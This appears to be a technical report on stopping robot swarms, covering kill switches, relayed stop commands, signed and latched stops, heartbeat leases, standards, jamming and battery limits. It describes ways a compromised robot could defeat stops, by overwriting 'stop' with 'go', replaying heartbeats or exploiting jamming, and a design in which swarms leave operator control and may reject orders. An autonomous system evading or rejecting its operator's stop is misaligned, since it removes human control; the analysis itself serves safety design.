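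The operator should therefore keep transmitting well beyond the calculated 1.4 seconds, which does no harm once the decision to crash the fleet is final. A second transmitter at another site would help with blocked signals, and one on another frequency would help with interference, provided the robots can receive it. The Range Commanders Council's standard instead requires a stronger signal, at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, in 95% of directions around the vehicle. That is about 16 times the minimum power, enough to make up for a fourfold increase in distance in open space.

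Kill switches can also fail together. The Army system has a single ground box, which runs on mains power and uses one antenna. If the box fails, every drone loses its kill switch, and by default they all keep flying. Identical air units can also share a software bug or a bad batch of batteries. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one such fault disables all 100 receivers. The average number of dead receivers is still one, but all 100 robots now stop 99% of the time, compared with 37% when receivers fail independently, and none stop the other 1% of the time.

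## Passing the stop command from robot to robot

A kill switch stops only the robots that its signal reaches. If the operator can reach only a few robots, those robots can repeat the stop command to their neighbours, which can repeat it to theirs, a process computer scientists call gossip. This can carry the command around a hill or far beyond the transmitter's range, but robots then rely on other robots to pass it on, and some of those may be broken or compromised.

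Robots pass on a stop command only if their designers have programmed them to. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a person steers a flock through one helper robot, and the "Stop" command holds only the helper in place. The flock members around the helper may keep reacting to it.

### From receiving to halting

DARPA, the US military's research agency, designed a relayed stop for its Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore tunnels and caves. After each run, staff had to walk into the course to fetch robots that might still be moving. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) told teams to fit a 9-gram radio receiver to every mobile robot heavier than half a kilogram. Staff carried handheld transmitters that sent the stop command 5 to 30 times a second, and any receiver that picked it up could rebroadcast it to others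 in its line of sight. Radio gates along the course, which tracked the robots during the run, also switched to broadcasting the stop command at full power.

A robot in such a system should go through five steps:

1. It receives the stop from the operator or a neighbour.
2. It verifies that the operator issued the stop and that the stop is current.
3. It latches the stop, so that only a valid release can clear it.
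4. It starts repeating the message, unchanged, to its neighbours.
5. It halts in its safe state.

A robot should verify a stop command before repeating it, so that it doesn't spread forgeries. It should then repeat the command before landing, because its neighbours could otherwise keep flying for another minute.

DARPA's receiver signaled a stop by switching one of its output pins to "high" and holding it there. The robot had to monitor that pin and stop completely within 30 seconds, which is reasonable for clearing a course but far too slow for a quadcopter that covers 300 m in that time. If a team read the pin through the robot's main computer, the stop also depended on that computer working. DARPA also required each team to have its own wireless stop and a stop control on the robot.

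### Why a stopped robot must keep its radio on

The robots nearest the operator usually receive the stop command first. If halting also shuts off their radios, they can't relay it to robots outside the operator's range. A hard stop should therefore cut power to the motors but leave the radio running. DARPA's receivers took their power from the robot, so an emergency stop that cut all power would also have stopped them from relaying the command. By the guide's figures, the radio draws at most about 0.7 watts, a tiny fraction of what a quadcopter needs to hover.

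Each robot needs to transmit the stop command more than once. If a quarter of messages are lost, a command that each robot sends once along a line of five hops reaches the far end only 24% of the time. Sending it four times per robot raises that to 98%. Other robots also need to be still transmitting when a robot that was behind a hill during the first round comes back into range.

Some swarm algorithms limit how often robots repeat a signal. In *CIMAX* (2019), a robot relays a signal after one second and then ignores incoming signals for a while, which prevents the signal from circulating forever. A latched stop doesn't need this protection, because receiving it again changes nothing. Repeated copies can still crowd the radio channel, and DARPA warned that its transmitters and receivers might flood the band during an emergency. In the invented swarm, if a quadcopter's six neighbours each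 repeated the stop ten times a second, they would send it 60 copies a second. Slowing to one repeat a second after the first ten seconds or so would cut this to six.

A robot on the ground also makes a worse relay. In *From Design to Deployment*, St-Onge, Varadharajan and colleagues (2020) report that robots in outdoor tests received fewer of their neighbours' messages before and during take-off than later in the mission, probably because uneven ground deflected the radio waves. Quadcopters should therefore start relaying the stop command before they land.

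### How fast a stop spreads through random contacts

The usual mathematical model divides time into rounds. In each round, every robot that knows the stop contacts one other robot, chosen at random from the whole swarm, and the message arrives with probability p. Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, show that the expected number of rounds until all n robots know is

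log₁₊ₚ n + (ln n)/p

plus or minus a constant that doesn't grow with n.

The first term covers the early rounds, when almost every contact reaches a robot that hasn't received the stop command, so the number of informed robots grows by a factor of 1 + p each round. The second term covers the end, when most contacts reach robots that already have the command. An uninformed robot then has a probability of about e⁻ᵖ of going through a round without receiving it. The number of uninformed robots therefore shrinks by that factor each round, and getting from n down to one takes about (ln n)/p rounds.

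For a swarm of 100:

| Delivery probability | Early rounds | Late rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| p = 0.75 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 14.4 |

At ten rounds a second, the stop takes about 1.1 seconds to spread if no messages are lost and 1.4 seconds if a quarter are lost. These figures are rough because the constant is unknown. With no loss (p = 1), the true average is between about 9.5 and 14.4 rounds, according to bounds that Doerr and Kostrygin quote from earlier work.

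Doerr, Huber and Levavi (2010) calculate in *Strong Robustness of Randomized Rumor Spreading Protocols* that losing half of all messages multiplies the time needed to inform every robot by 1.828. The factor is below two because the number of informed robots still grows by half in each early round instead of doubling, which makes that phase only 1.71 times as long.

Members that accept the stop but refuse to relay it do little harm in this model. If five of the 100 do so, the effect on the other 95 is roughly that of lowering p from 0.75 to 0.71, which adds about half a round. The effect is small because, with gossip, each robot is likely to hear the stop several times. *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (Doerr, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that inform all working members with only n − 1 messages, even if an adversary chooses which members are dead.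 These methods assume that a caller notices when a contact is dead. But a compromised robot could accept the message and not relay it, and every robot it was supposed to inform would miss the stop.

Gossip also doesn't show the operator when the message has reached every robot. *A Parallel Distributed Strategy for Arraying a Scattered Robot Swarm* (2015) explains an "echo" algorithm that does. Each robot passes the message on, waits until it has heard from all its neighbours, then replies to the robot that informed it. When the starting robot has heard from all its neighbours, every robot has the message. But one robot that falls silent partway through can block the final confirmation, and a compromised robot can reply correctly and keep flying.

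### Crossing a swarm that is spread out

The formula assumes that any robot can contact any other. But robots with short-range radios can contact only their neighbours, so the time depends mainly on the number of hops across the swarm. *Rumor Spreading on Random Regular Graphs and Expanders* (2010) cites a proof that on random spatial networks, the time is essentially proportional to this number. For a flat swarm of constant density, it grows roughly with the square root of n, as *Towards Communication-Efficient Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2024) shows for a comparable computer network.

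If the invented swarm of 100 filled a square, it would be about 580 m on each side and 820 m along the diagonal. With a radio range of 80 m, a stop command would need at least 11 hops to travel from corner to corner. At ten broadcasts a second, that takes 1.1 seconds, or perhaps two with lost messages and indirect routes. A quadcopter at the far corner would fly 20 m in those two seconds before it began to react. A swarm of 10,000 at the same density would need ten times as many hops, whereas spreading the command through random contacts would take only twice as many rounds as in the swarm of 100.

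The best-known experiments on message loss come from *Buzz* (Pinciroli, Lee-Brown and Beltrame, 2015), which introduces a programming language for robot swarms. The researchers scattered 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated wheeled robots over a square floor and had them agree on the highest identity number in the swarm. This task is a fair stand-in for passing on a stop command, because the highest number starts at one robot and has to reach all the others. The researchers tested five rates of message loss, from none to 95%, and ran each combination of swarm size and loss rate 100 times.

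When up to 75% of messages were lost, the loss rate had practically no effect on how quickly the robots agreed, and the size of the swarm had little effect. With 1,000 robots and 75% loss, agreement took at most 15 steps of 0.1 seconds each. At 95% loss, agreement was obviously slower. Pinciroli and colleagues explain that each robot had more than three neighbours on average, so some messages still got through when three out of four were lost.

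The same reasoning applies to the invented swarm, where each quadcopter has six neighbours:

| Message loss | Chance of missing all six neighbours in one step | Average wait if only one neighbour is transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02% | 1.3 steps |
| 75% | 18% | 4 steps |
| 95% | 74% | 20 steps |

Two conditions in the simulation made the stop command easier to spread. The floor for 1,000 robots was only about 15 m on a side, so the swarm was dense, and each message had the same independent chance of being lost. The Army's kill-switch tests showed that real losses can come in clusters.

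### How "go" can overwrite "stop"

Buzz robots share information through a table, and each robot keeps its own copy. Pinciroli and colleagues call this virtual stigmergy, after the way ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings. Each entry has a name, a value, a timestamp and the number of the robot that last changed it. A robot that changes an entry broadcasts the new version. Neighbours adopt it and pass it on if its timestamp is higher than the one they have, and ignore it if the timestamp is lower. If the timestamps are the same, they keep the version from the robot with the higher number, unless the programmer has supplied another rule.

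Reading an entry also triggers a broadcast. Neighbours with a newer version send it back, and those with an older one update theirs. Robots that missed a message can catch up this way, but only if some robot keeps reading or writing that entry. A programmer who stored the stop command in the table would therefore want every robot to read that entry at every step.

Other researchers have kept using this memory, for example to coordinate a radiation clean-up in *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (2024). It works well for sharing task lists, but storing an ordinary "stop" entry there would be dangerous. If the operator's stop has timestamp 7, a compromised member can write "go" with timestamp 8, and every healthy robot that receives it will accept it and spread it. A tie-breaking rule that favours "stop" wouldn't help, because the timestamps differ. If the attacker chose the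 highest timestamp the software allows, the operator could never write a newer entry.

This can also go wrong without an attacker. The timestamps are counters that rise with each change, not clock times. Suppose the swarm splits into two groups and the operator stops one of them, giving the entry a timestamp of 8. The other group keeps working and changes the entry many times, raising its timestamp to 27. When the groups meet again, the "go" from the working group replaces the stop and sets the halted robots moving.

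### Signed and latched stops

With a latch, a robot that has accepted a stop ignores every later message except a valid release, regardless of timestamps. When a halted group meets a working one, the working group therefore stops.

The latch has to survive a restart. DARPA's receivers returned to normal operation whenever they restarted, so a brief power cut could release the stop. The robot's computer could also clear the latch by sending the receiver a short command. Contest rules forbade this during an official run unless staff allowed it, but a compromised computer could send the command anyway. A safer receiver would store the stop in nonvolatile memory and clear it only after verifying a release command from the operator.

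Robots can use digital signatures to check who issued a command. The operator signs the stop command with a private key, and each robot carries a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them, so taking a robot apart doesn't help an attacker forge a command. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes. That is too long for the Army's kill switch, which had to keep its messages to one byte, but it fits easily in the 250-byte radio frames that St-Onge and colleagues used.

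DARPA instead gave each team's receivers a shared secret encryption key, mainly so that stray signals couldn't stop a team's robots during a scored run. This was adequate for a contest, but in a hostile setting, anyone who extracted the key from one receiver could send commands that the others would accept.

An attacker can record a signed stop command during Monday's test and broadcast it on Tuesday, and the signature will still be valid. Robots can't reject all copies, because gossip spreads the command by copying it. The signed text therefore needs a mission number and a serial number so that a robot can tell whether the stop is current. Each release has to name the stop it ends. Otherwise an attacker could cancel a new stop by replaying an old release, or a robot returning from behind a hill could halt everyone again with a stop that the operator had already lifted.

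If an attacker steals the operator's private key, none of this helps. Separate keys for stopping and releasing would limit the damage. A thief with only the stop key could cause false stops, which would be dangerous if stopping cut the power to 100 quadcopters in the air, but couldn't restart a swarm that the operator had halted. The stop key has to be ready at any moment, but the release key can stay locked away until someone needs it.

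Signatures and latches prevent a compromised member from turning a stop into a "go", but it can still ignore the stop, jam the channel or refuse to relay. In the hypothetical swarm, five quadcopters are compromised and each quadcopter has six neighbours, so every healthy one has at least one healthy neighbour. The five could still isolate a larger group if they occupied a narrow part of the swarm.

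### Sending new code instead

An operator might also try to halt a swarm by replacing its program. In the system that St-Onge and colleagues describe, robots spread the latest version number by gossip, and a robot with an older version requests the update from its neighbours. Before switching, the robots enter a standby state, such as hovering, until they agree on the version, so starting an update already acts as a kind of relayed soft stop.

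Spreading a software update from robot to robot is a slow way to stop a swarm. In *SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025), a full update of a drone's image-recognition model takes 240 packets, which the simulated drones send at ten a second, so each transfer takes at least 24 seconds. In the gossip method the paper tests, a drone needs the complete update before it can pass it on. The update would therefore take more than four minutes to cross the 11 hops of the hypothetical swarm, even if no packets were lost. A patch containing only an instruction to land would be much smaller, but a stop command fits into one packet.

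Geng and colleagues propose dividing the swarm into groups whose leaders fly to the drone carrying the update, collect the update and take it back to their groups. They tested this in simulations with 20 to 500 drones and message losses of up to 75%. With 500 drones, it was on average 47.7% faster than gossip. However, it relies on the leaders flying where they should, which an operator who has lost command can't count on.

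The rules for finishing an update are also wrong for a stop. If a drone doesn't respond in time, its leader removes it from the list and carries on. In the gossip version, the swarm counts as updated once no transmitting drone has received a request for two seconds. A drone with a dead radio sends no requests, so the swarm would count as updated while that drone was still running its old program. This may be acceptable for a software update, but a stop has to account for the drones that don't respond.

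Updates are also more useful to an attacker than stop commands, because a forged update can make robots do anything, including ignore future stops, while a forged stop can only halt them. *OTA Updates for Robotic Swarms*, from MIST Lab, the Montreal group behind the Buzz update system, describes encrypting each patch so that decrypting it requires the previous version of the code. The lab considers an attacker unlikely to have that code, but every robot carries it, so one captured robot might be enough. The stop function would be safer on a separate receiver that updates can't change.

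### Few field tests

Hardly any tests of relayed emergency stops have been published, and none appears to have measured a stop on a real swarm. DARPA's 2019 guide specifies the system but doesn't report how many robots stopped because of a relayed signal, or how quickly. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2024) offered the same design to teams in its Triage Challenge, also without results.

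Direct stops are easier to test than relayed ones. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose remote emergency stop was switched 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall at 12 m. The stop worked reliably, and the longest delay was about twice a person's reaction time. A comparable test for a swarm would put most robots out of the operator's range, switch off some of the relays and measure how long the last robot takes to halt.

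There is some field evidence that swarms can relay messages other than a stop. In four outdoor missions by St-Onge and colleagues, the operator sent the take-off order to one drone, which shared it with the rest of a team of five or six robots. All four missions succeeded, but every robot had a backup pilot, and the published times include take-off and waiting for agreement, so they don't measure how fast the order travelled. Davis, Chung and colleagues tested methods for sharing information across large drone swarms in simulation and in live flights (*Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination*, 2016). These results are encouraging because a stop needs only one short message, which makes it simpler than most shared data. But they can't show how a swarm relays messages while its members are landing or losing power.

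### Partitions

If the swarm has split into groups that can't exchange messages, repeating the stop command won't get it from one group to another. Such splits are a common problem for mobile robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a radio network for underground robots that was built around reconnecting quickly because its designers expected links to break often.

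A swarm can be well connected on average and still contain a robot with no neighbours. Suppose the invented quadcopters were scattered at random and had an average of six neighbours, instead of exactly six each. Each quadcopter would have an e⁻⁶ chance, or about 0.25%, of having no neighbours. Among 100, the chance that at least one was alone at any given moment would be roughly one in five, and higher once we account for those at the edge, which have fewer neighbours.

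A narrow connection is nearly as bad. *Tight Bounds for Rumor Spreading with Vertex Expansion* (2013) gives the example of two tightly linked groups joined by a single link, where the time a message takes to spread through random contacts grows in proportion to the number of members. With 50 robots in each group, the two at the ends of the link would need about 25 rounds on average before one contacted the other. Robots that broadcast to all their neighbours at once avoid this delay, but the stop command still can't cross if either of those two robots is dead or compromised.

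Robots can repair a partition in their network by moving. *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (2019) describes robots that treat a neighbour as failed when its status messages stop, then move to bridge the gap. A robot that has obeyed a stop command can no longer move to reconnect with the others. If it also goes silent, robots that haven't received the command may treat it as failed and fly towards it. If it keeps transmitting the command, any robot that comes back into range will receive it. A robot that never comes back will halt only if something on board triggers the stop, such as a timer that expires after too long without a message.

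## Stopping when the operator's signal goes silent

A timer can stop a robot that has lost contact with all the others only if the robot needs continuing permission to run. Permission that expires unless somebody renews it is called a lease. The operator's transmitter sends a short message, called a heartbeat, several times a second. Each heartbeat renews the lease for a few seconds by restarting a watchdog timer on the robot, which triggers the safe state if it runs out.

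Unlike a stop command, a lease can stop a robot without any message reaching it. When the operator switches off the transmitter, the whole swarm stops, including any robot behind a hill. The Army's kill switch couldn't stop a robot this way because its relay stayed closed when the link dropped.

### An idea from file servers

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that shared files. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, which had to make sure that nobody worked from an outdated copy. Telling a workstation to discard its copy didn't work if the workstation had crashed or lost its connection. The server therefore guaranteed each workstation that a file wouldn't change for a fixed term, such as 10 seconds, without that workstation's approval. If somebody wanted to change the file and a workstation didn't answer, the server made the change after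 the term ran out.

The server did not need a message from the workstation to determine that the old copy was no longer in use. Likewise, a few seconds after the last heartbeat, a swarm operator can tell anyone waiting to walk onto the field that every robot with a working timer has stopped, even if none of them can report it.

For files that everyone read and hardly anyone changed, the server could broadcast one renewal to all workstations at regular intervals. To change such a file, the server left it out of the next broadcast and waited for the last renewal to expire. An operator could likewise renew all 100 robots in the invented swarm with a single broadcast and stop one robot by leaving its number out.

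The length of the lease was a compromise here too. A 10-second term cut the server's checking traffic to a tenth of what it was without leases. Longer terms saved little more and made everyone wait longer after a failure. Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later version of the Andrew file system, whose leases were in effect unlimited. A workstation that lost contact there could keep using outdated data for up to ten minutes.

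The guarantee doesn't cover certain Byzantine failures, such as a broken clock. It would also fail if a workstation ignored its expired lease or a robot were compromised.

### How long a robot can keep going

Counting from the operator's last heartbeat, a robot with a working timer comes to rest within

L + ε + B

where L is the length of the lease, ε is the largest possible clock error and B is the braking time. In the invented swarm, a quadcopter flying at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to reach a hover. With a 2-second lease and a clock error of 0.1 seconds, it is hovering after 3.8 seconds at the latest and has travelled no more than about 29 m. It should then land.

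The bound holds only if the countdown starts when the operator sends the heartbeat. If it starts when the heartbeat arrives, any delay on the way adds to the running time. Gray and Cheriton deal with this by shortening the lease at the receiving end to

max(0, L − d − ε)

where d is the time the message spends in transit and processing. A robot that follows this rule stops early rather than late.

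A slow clock is dangerous because, as Gray and Cheriton point out, the holder of a lease may keep using it after it has expired. A fast clock only ends the lease too soon, which for a robot means more false stops. Ordinary drift hardly matters over a short flight, because a quartz clock that is off by 50 parts per million gains or loses 0.045 seconds in 15 minutes. A robot that sets its clock by satellite signals is at greater risk, since an attacker who fakes those signals might be able to hold the clock back and extend the lease.

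### Why the watchdog belongs on the motor controller

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen without a watchdog. Hidden researchers used gamepads to steer two wheeled robots carrying rubbish barrels in public squares in Manhattan and Brooklyn. The commands travelled over Wi-Fi to a small computer on the robot, which passed them to the motor controller. The researcher held down a button to move the robot and released it to stop.

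That last step depended on the radio. In early tests, the motor controller kept executing the last message it had received, for example when a robot left radio range just before the stop command reached it. The researcher could then do nothing from the gamepad because no messages were getting through.

To fix this, the team added a watchdog timer to the motor controller board. The control program sends commands continuously, even if only to stand still, and each one resets the timer. After one second without a command, the board shuts down the motors, whatever the last command was. They stay off until a researcher runs a script to reset them.

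A watchdog on the small computer would have detected the lost Wi-Fi connection, but it would have frozen along with the computer. The motor controller stops receiving messages whether the connection is lost, the computer freezes or a cable breaks.

Stopping when the signal was lost was simple for Bu and colleagues' robots because a person sent every movement command. A swarm robot's own computer produces the commands, so a working computer would keep resetting the motor controller's watchdog after the operator's signal stopped. The robot therefore needs one timer for the operator's heartbeat and another for the computer. A heartbeat timer on a separate chip that verifies the heartbeats itself and can cut off the motors would stop even the five compromised quadcopters, unless the attacker had also compromised the chip.

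To avoid crashing a healthy quadcopter, the chip could first signal the autopilot to land, then cut the power only if the rotors are still turning a minute or two later. A compromised quadcopter could keep flying during that delay, covering 600 m each minute at 10 m/s.

### What the standards require

Standards for wireless machine control treat silence as a reason to stop. In its standard 62745, IEC (2017) distinguishes an active stop, which follows a stop signal from the operator's device, from a passive stop, which follows the absence of a valid signal. A passive stop happens whether the device is out of range, its battery is flat, or interference is blocking its signal.

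A signal is valid only if it passes error checks and carries the machine's address, so that noise can't renew the permission. A system can meet the standard by showing that a corrupted message has less than a one-in-100-million chance of passing unnoticed when one bit in 1,000 is wrong. The standard's version of a heartbeat is the "neutral frame", a message that keeps the connection alive without starting anything hazardous.

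The machine must not start moving again just because the signal returns. It ignores operating commands until it has received a neutral frame, and the operator must then take a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. In a swarm, this rule would keep 95 landed quadcopters from taking off together as soon as a jammer stopped transmitting.

A draft second edition from IEC (2025) requires an automatic stop function and adds levels of protection against jamming and against attackers who record and replay signals. Publication is planned for 2027. Both editions cover only links to an operator's control station, so neither covers heartbeats that robots send one another.

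The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically and immediately if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The regulation does not set the length of that time. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

A different rule covers autonomous mobile machinery, which is closer to a swarm of wheeled robots. Where relevant, such machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. It must not be able to operate while this function is inactive, which on a strict reading means a lost link would halt it. But the regulation also describes supervision as "non permanent", so short gaps may be acceptable.

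### Two seconds or three

In the invented swarm, the operator sends five heartbeats a second, and each robot independently misses a quarter of them. If a robot misses ten in a row, its 2-second lease runs out and it halts, even though it is healthy.

Every such run begins with a heartbeat that the robot receives, followed by m that it misses. If N is the number of robots, r the number of heartbeats per second and q the chance of missing one, the swarm's false stops per hour come to

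3,600 × N × r × (1 − q) × qᵐ

For m = 10, this gives 1.29. The travel distances below include braking and a clock error of 0.1 seconds.

| Lease | Misses in a row | False stops in the whole swarm | Furthest travel after the last heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 | about 1,300 an hour | 19 m |
| 2 s | 10 | about 1.3 an hour | 29 m |
| 3 s | 15 | one in 800 hours | 39 m |
| 4 s | 20 | one in 800,000 hours | 49 m |

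Each second added to the lease lets a quadcopter travel another 10 m before stopping, but makes false stops about 1,000 times rarer. With a 2-second lease, more than a quarter of 15-minute flights would have at least one false stop, compared with about one in 3,200 with a 3-second lease. Three seconds looks like the better choice unless the extra 10 m would take a quadcopter over people.

Sending heartbeats faster works better still, but only if losses are independent. In that case, at ten heartbeats a second, a 2-second lease allows 20 misses, and false stops fall to one in about 400,000 hours with no extra travel. In the Army's field test, however, heartbeats dropped out for up to a few seconds at a time.

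Suppose something blocks each quadcopter's reception completely for 2.5 seconds once an hour, on top of the ordinary losses. A 2-second lease then causes 100 false stops an hour across the swarm, however frequent the heartbeats. A 3-second lease is longer than the blockage, but it still expires if two or three ordinary misses occur just before or after. That happens in about one blockage in ten, so the swarm has ten false stops an hour, compared with one in 800 hours without the blockages. A 4-second lease reduces this to roughly one in 40 hours.

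A designer should therefore base the lease on the longest gaps measured in the field, because the average loss is a poor guide to them. The response to an expired lease matters too. If a quadcopter hovers after two seconds and starts to land only after ten, it loses a few seconds of flying time in most false stops. However, if it resumed by itself when the heartbeat returned, it would break the rule in the IEC standard, at least where the movement is hazardous.

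### When robots relay the heartbeat

Robots can relay heartbeats as they do a stop command. This prevents many false stops, since a robot that misses the operator's transmission can pick up a neighbour's copy. But if the heartbeat message is badly designed, relaying it can defeat the lease completely.

A group of 30 robots behind a hill may lose contact with the operator. In a careless design, each robot with a valid lease signals to its neighbours that the operator is present, and they renew their own leases in response. The robots keep renewing one another's leases, so the group keeps running after the operator has switched off the transmitter. This can happen even if no robot is faulty or compromised.

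The renewal therefore has to come from the operator alone, not from a member of the swarm, and each heartbeat needs the operator's signature, as a relayed stop command does. Zhu and colleagues ran their swarm without a remote control station. If its "brain" robot issued the heartbeats, the robot that replaced it after a failure would presumably keep issuing them, and the signal would never stop.

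A signature doesn't show when the operator sent the message. Suppose signed heartbeats carry only a serial number, and the only link to the 30 robots runs through a compromised member. That member can store one minute of heartbeats, 300 in all, each of them genuine and new to the group. If it releases one every 1.9 seconds, the robots keep running for nine and a half minutes.

With a time stamp inside the signed message, the robot can count its lease from the stamped time, so every copy of a heartbeat expires at the same moment, whichever route it took and however long somebody held it back. Gray and Cheriton suggest explicit time stamps as one way to detect faulty clocks. A robot should also discard old messages that have piled up during a delay, as Bu and colleagues recommend for movement commands.

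With time stamps, however, the time spent relaying a heartbeat counts against its lease. A message takes between 1.1 and about two seconds to cross the invented swarm from corner to corner, so a heartbeat with a 2-second lease would reach the far corner with at most 0.9 seconds left, and possibly none. A swarm that depends on relays would need a lease of about four seconds, which adds 20 m to the distance a quadcopter can travel after the operator goes silent.

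### Should silence mean stop?

Designers disagree about whether a robot should stop when it loses its operator's signal. The argument for stopping is that the robot can't tell whether the transmitter broke, the operator collapsed, or the operator deliberately switched off the signal. If it carries on, it may be disobeying an order to stop, and nobody can correct its mistakes. An unnecessary stop usually only causes a delay.

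The case for continuing without a signal comes from missions in which losing it is normal. If a robot exploring a cave halted whenever it lost the signal, it would stop within the first few bends, and someone would have to go in and retrieve it. Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing, as it was for the robotaxis that halted on Wuhan's elevated roads.

*Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, October 2026) presents a general design for swarms that continue working without their operator. The robots follow a central planner while conditions are good and coordinate among themselves when central control becomes too burdensome or too risky. One trigger for the switch is losing the human operator to fatigue, distraction or a failed link to the ground station. Zhou and Hunt treat lost connections as an expected part of underground missions, so a group that moves out of range continues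 its task and reports back when it returns.

They also consider hostile settings, where an enemy can detect and locate a radio link to an operator, so robots may have good reason to cut the link themselves. This argument applies particularly to two-way links, since a heartbeat can be sent one way, from the operator to silent robots. The operator's transmitter would still reveal its own position, and robots that relay the signal would reveal theirs.

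Formally, Zhou and Hunt compare two costs. A group of robots leaves central control when

J_C > J_D + h

where J_C is the cost of central control, including penalties for problems such as threats or a lost operator, J_D is the cost of working without it, and h is a margin that stops the group from switching back and forth. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to put a computing overload and the risk of detection on one scale.

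In this formula, the central planner decides when to give up control. But a planner whose link has just failed can't send the robots a message, so they would have to infer the loss from silence, presumably with a timer. The design would then need the same heartbeat and watchdog as one that stops the robots. When the timer ran out, though, the robots would switch to decentralized control rather than stop, because that is the formula's only other mode.

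Returning a swarm to central control is harder than releasing it from that control. In Zhou and Hunt's scheme, robots that can't reach the operator or no longer trust the command channel decide locally when to return to central control, and confirm the decision by agreement within the group. Robots that suspect the channel is corrupted may also reject orders that look abnormal, which might well include an order to abandon the mission. A signed stop command should therefore take effect without a vote, whether the swarm is under central or local control, although an attacker with a stolen key could then halt the swarm too.

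The evidence for the design is still limited. Zhou and Hunt simulated only the switch caused by an overloaded planner. That switch worked without flickering between modes, but they haven't tested the loss of an operator, jamming or a compromised command channel. They warn of a "window of vulnerability" when some robots have switched and others haven't, which is the mixture a patchy radio signal would produce.

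The Range Commanders Council's rule for US test ranges falls between the two positions. It lets a self-flying vehicle that has lost its termination link continue inside its cleared area. A range can allow this because it controls the ground underneath. The rule is for tests and doesn't establish what a drone should do in combat, where there may be no cleared area.

### What a jammer can do

An attacker can trigger a stop by jamming the operator's frequency. If the whole hypothetical swarm were jammed and its quadcopters had a 2-second lease, the 95 healthy ones would be hovering within four seconds and would then land wherever they were. A rescue swarm would abandon its search, and a swarm above a crowd would come down on it. The attacker would need only a strong enough transmitter, with no key or knowledge of the software. The calculated rate of 1.3 false stops an hour doesn't account for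 jamming, because it assumes that robots lose messages independently.

If the quadcopters are programmed to continue their task when the operator's signal goes silent, a jammer can keep the operator from stopping them, because neither a stop command nor a kill switch on the jammed frequency will reach them. They may still coordinate with each other, since a message from a neighbour 50 m away can get through interference that blocks a transmitter a kilometre away. An attacker who wanted the swarm to do damage would only have to wait until it was on a dangerous course and then switch on the jammer.

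A receiver can tell a noisy channel from a quiet one, but programming the robots to continue in noise and stop in quiet would let anyone who can jam the channel keep the swarm running after the operator switches off the heartbeat. Also sending the heartbeat on a second frequency helps more, because an attacker has to block both.

An operator could also set a different term for each of a robot's functions, as Gray and Cheriton's server could for each file and workstation. A crop-spraying drone might lose permission to spray after two seconds, permission to continue its route after 30, and permission to do anything except land after two minutes. A jammer could then interrupt the work but couldn't keep the drone in the air.

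Cave robots and military drones could have much longer leases, provided the leases still expire. Without an expiry, the robots would lose the only stop that works without a link. In the invented swarm, a ten-minute lease would let a quadcopter fly 6 km after the last heartbeat. A lease of more than 15 minutes would never stop the quadcopter, because its battery would run out first.

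## Limits on energy and running time

An empty battery brings a quadcopter down without any message, position fix or action by its software. This happens even if the quadcopter is out of range, its computer has frozen or an attacker controls it. If a motor controller sticks at full throttle, the battery empties sooner.

The drawback of waiting for batteries to run out is the delay. In the ATSB's timeline of the Docklands accident, the last working drone was back at the launch site ten minutes after the launch command, so a 15-minute battery wouldn't have stopped anything. A drone that runs out of energy also stops abruptly, in a place the operator didn't choose. A quadcopter normally lands while it still has some charge, but a compromised one can keep flying until its motors can no longer hold it up.

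### How far a runaway robot can get

A robot's reach is

R = (v + w) × T

where v is its speed, w is any tailwind and T is the running time left. A quadcopter in the invented swarm flies at 10 m/s for 15 minutes, so it can get 9 km away in still air, or 13.5 km with a tailwind of 5 m/s. In still air it could come down anywhere in a circle of 254 km², more than 700 times the area of the swarm. The area grows with the square of the time, so cutting the time to five minutes shrinks the circle to 28 km².

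Wheeled robots run for longer but don't get as far. Liu, Deferme and colleagues, in *CapBot*, compare several research robots with their own, which stores energy in supercapacitors instead of a battery. Multiplying running time by top speed gives each robot's reach:

| Robot | Running time | Top speed | Reach on one charge | Time to recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilobot | 3 h | 0.04 km/h | 120 m | 4 h |
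| GRITSBot | 30 min | 0.9 km/h | 450 m | about 30 min |
| CapBot | 51 min | 0.73 km/h | 620 m | 16 s |
| e-puck | 3 h | 0.9 km/h | 2.7 km | 2 h |
| Invented quadcopter | 15 min | 36 km/h | 9 km | not specified |

Anyone can walk after a runaway Kilobot and pick it up. For a quadcopter, the operator needs a tighter limit than a full battery.

### Loading less charge or fitting a timer

One way to shorten the reach is to take off with less charge. A healthy quadcopter still has to finish its task and land, which takes

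T = T_task + d/v + h/u + m

where d is the distance to the landing place, h the height, u the rate of descent and m a safety margin. Suppose the task takes five minutes and the landing place is up to 820 m away, the diagonal of the invented swarm. The quadcopter then descends from 50 m at 1 m/s, with 30 seconds to spare. It needs 7 minutes 42 seconds of power, of which 2 minutes 42 seconds are reserve. A compromised member can spend the reserve on getting away, but its reach is now 4.6 km, about half what it was.

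A battery's charge is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues put the typical error for lithium batteries at 10–20%. If a full charge lasts 15 minutes, an error of 20% of capacity is three minutes, more than the whole reserve. An operator who loaded three extra minutes to be sure of a safe landing might give a compromised member six minutes more than the task and landing require, because the battery could also hold three minutes more than estimated.

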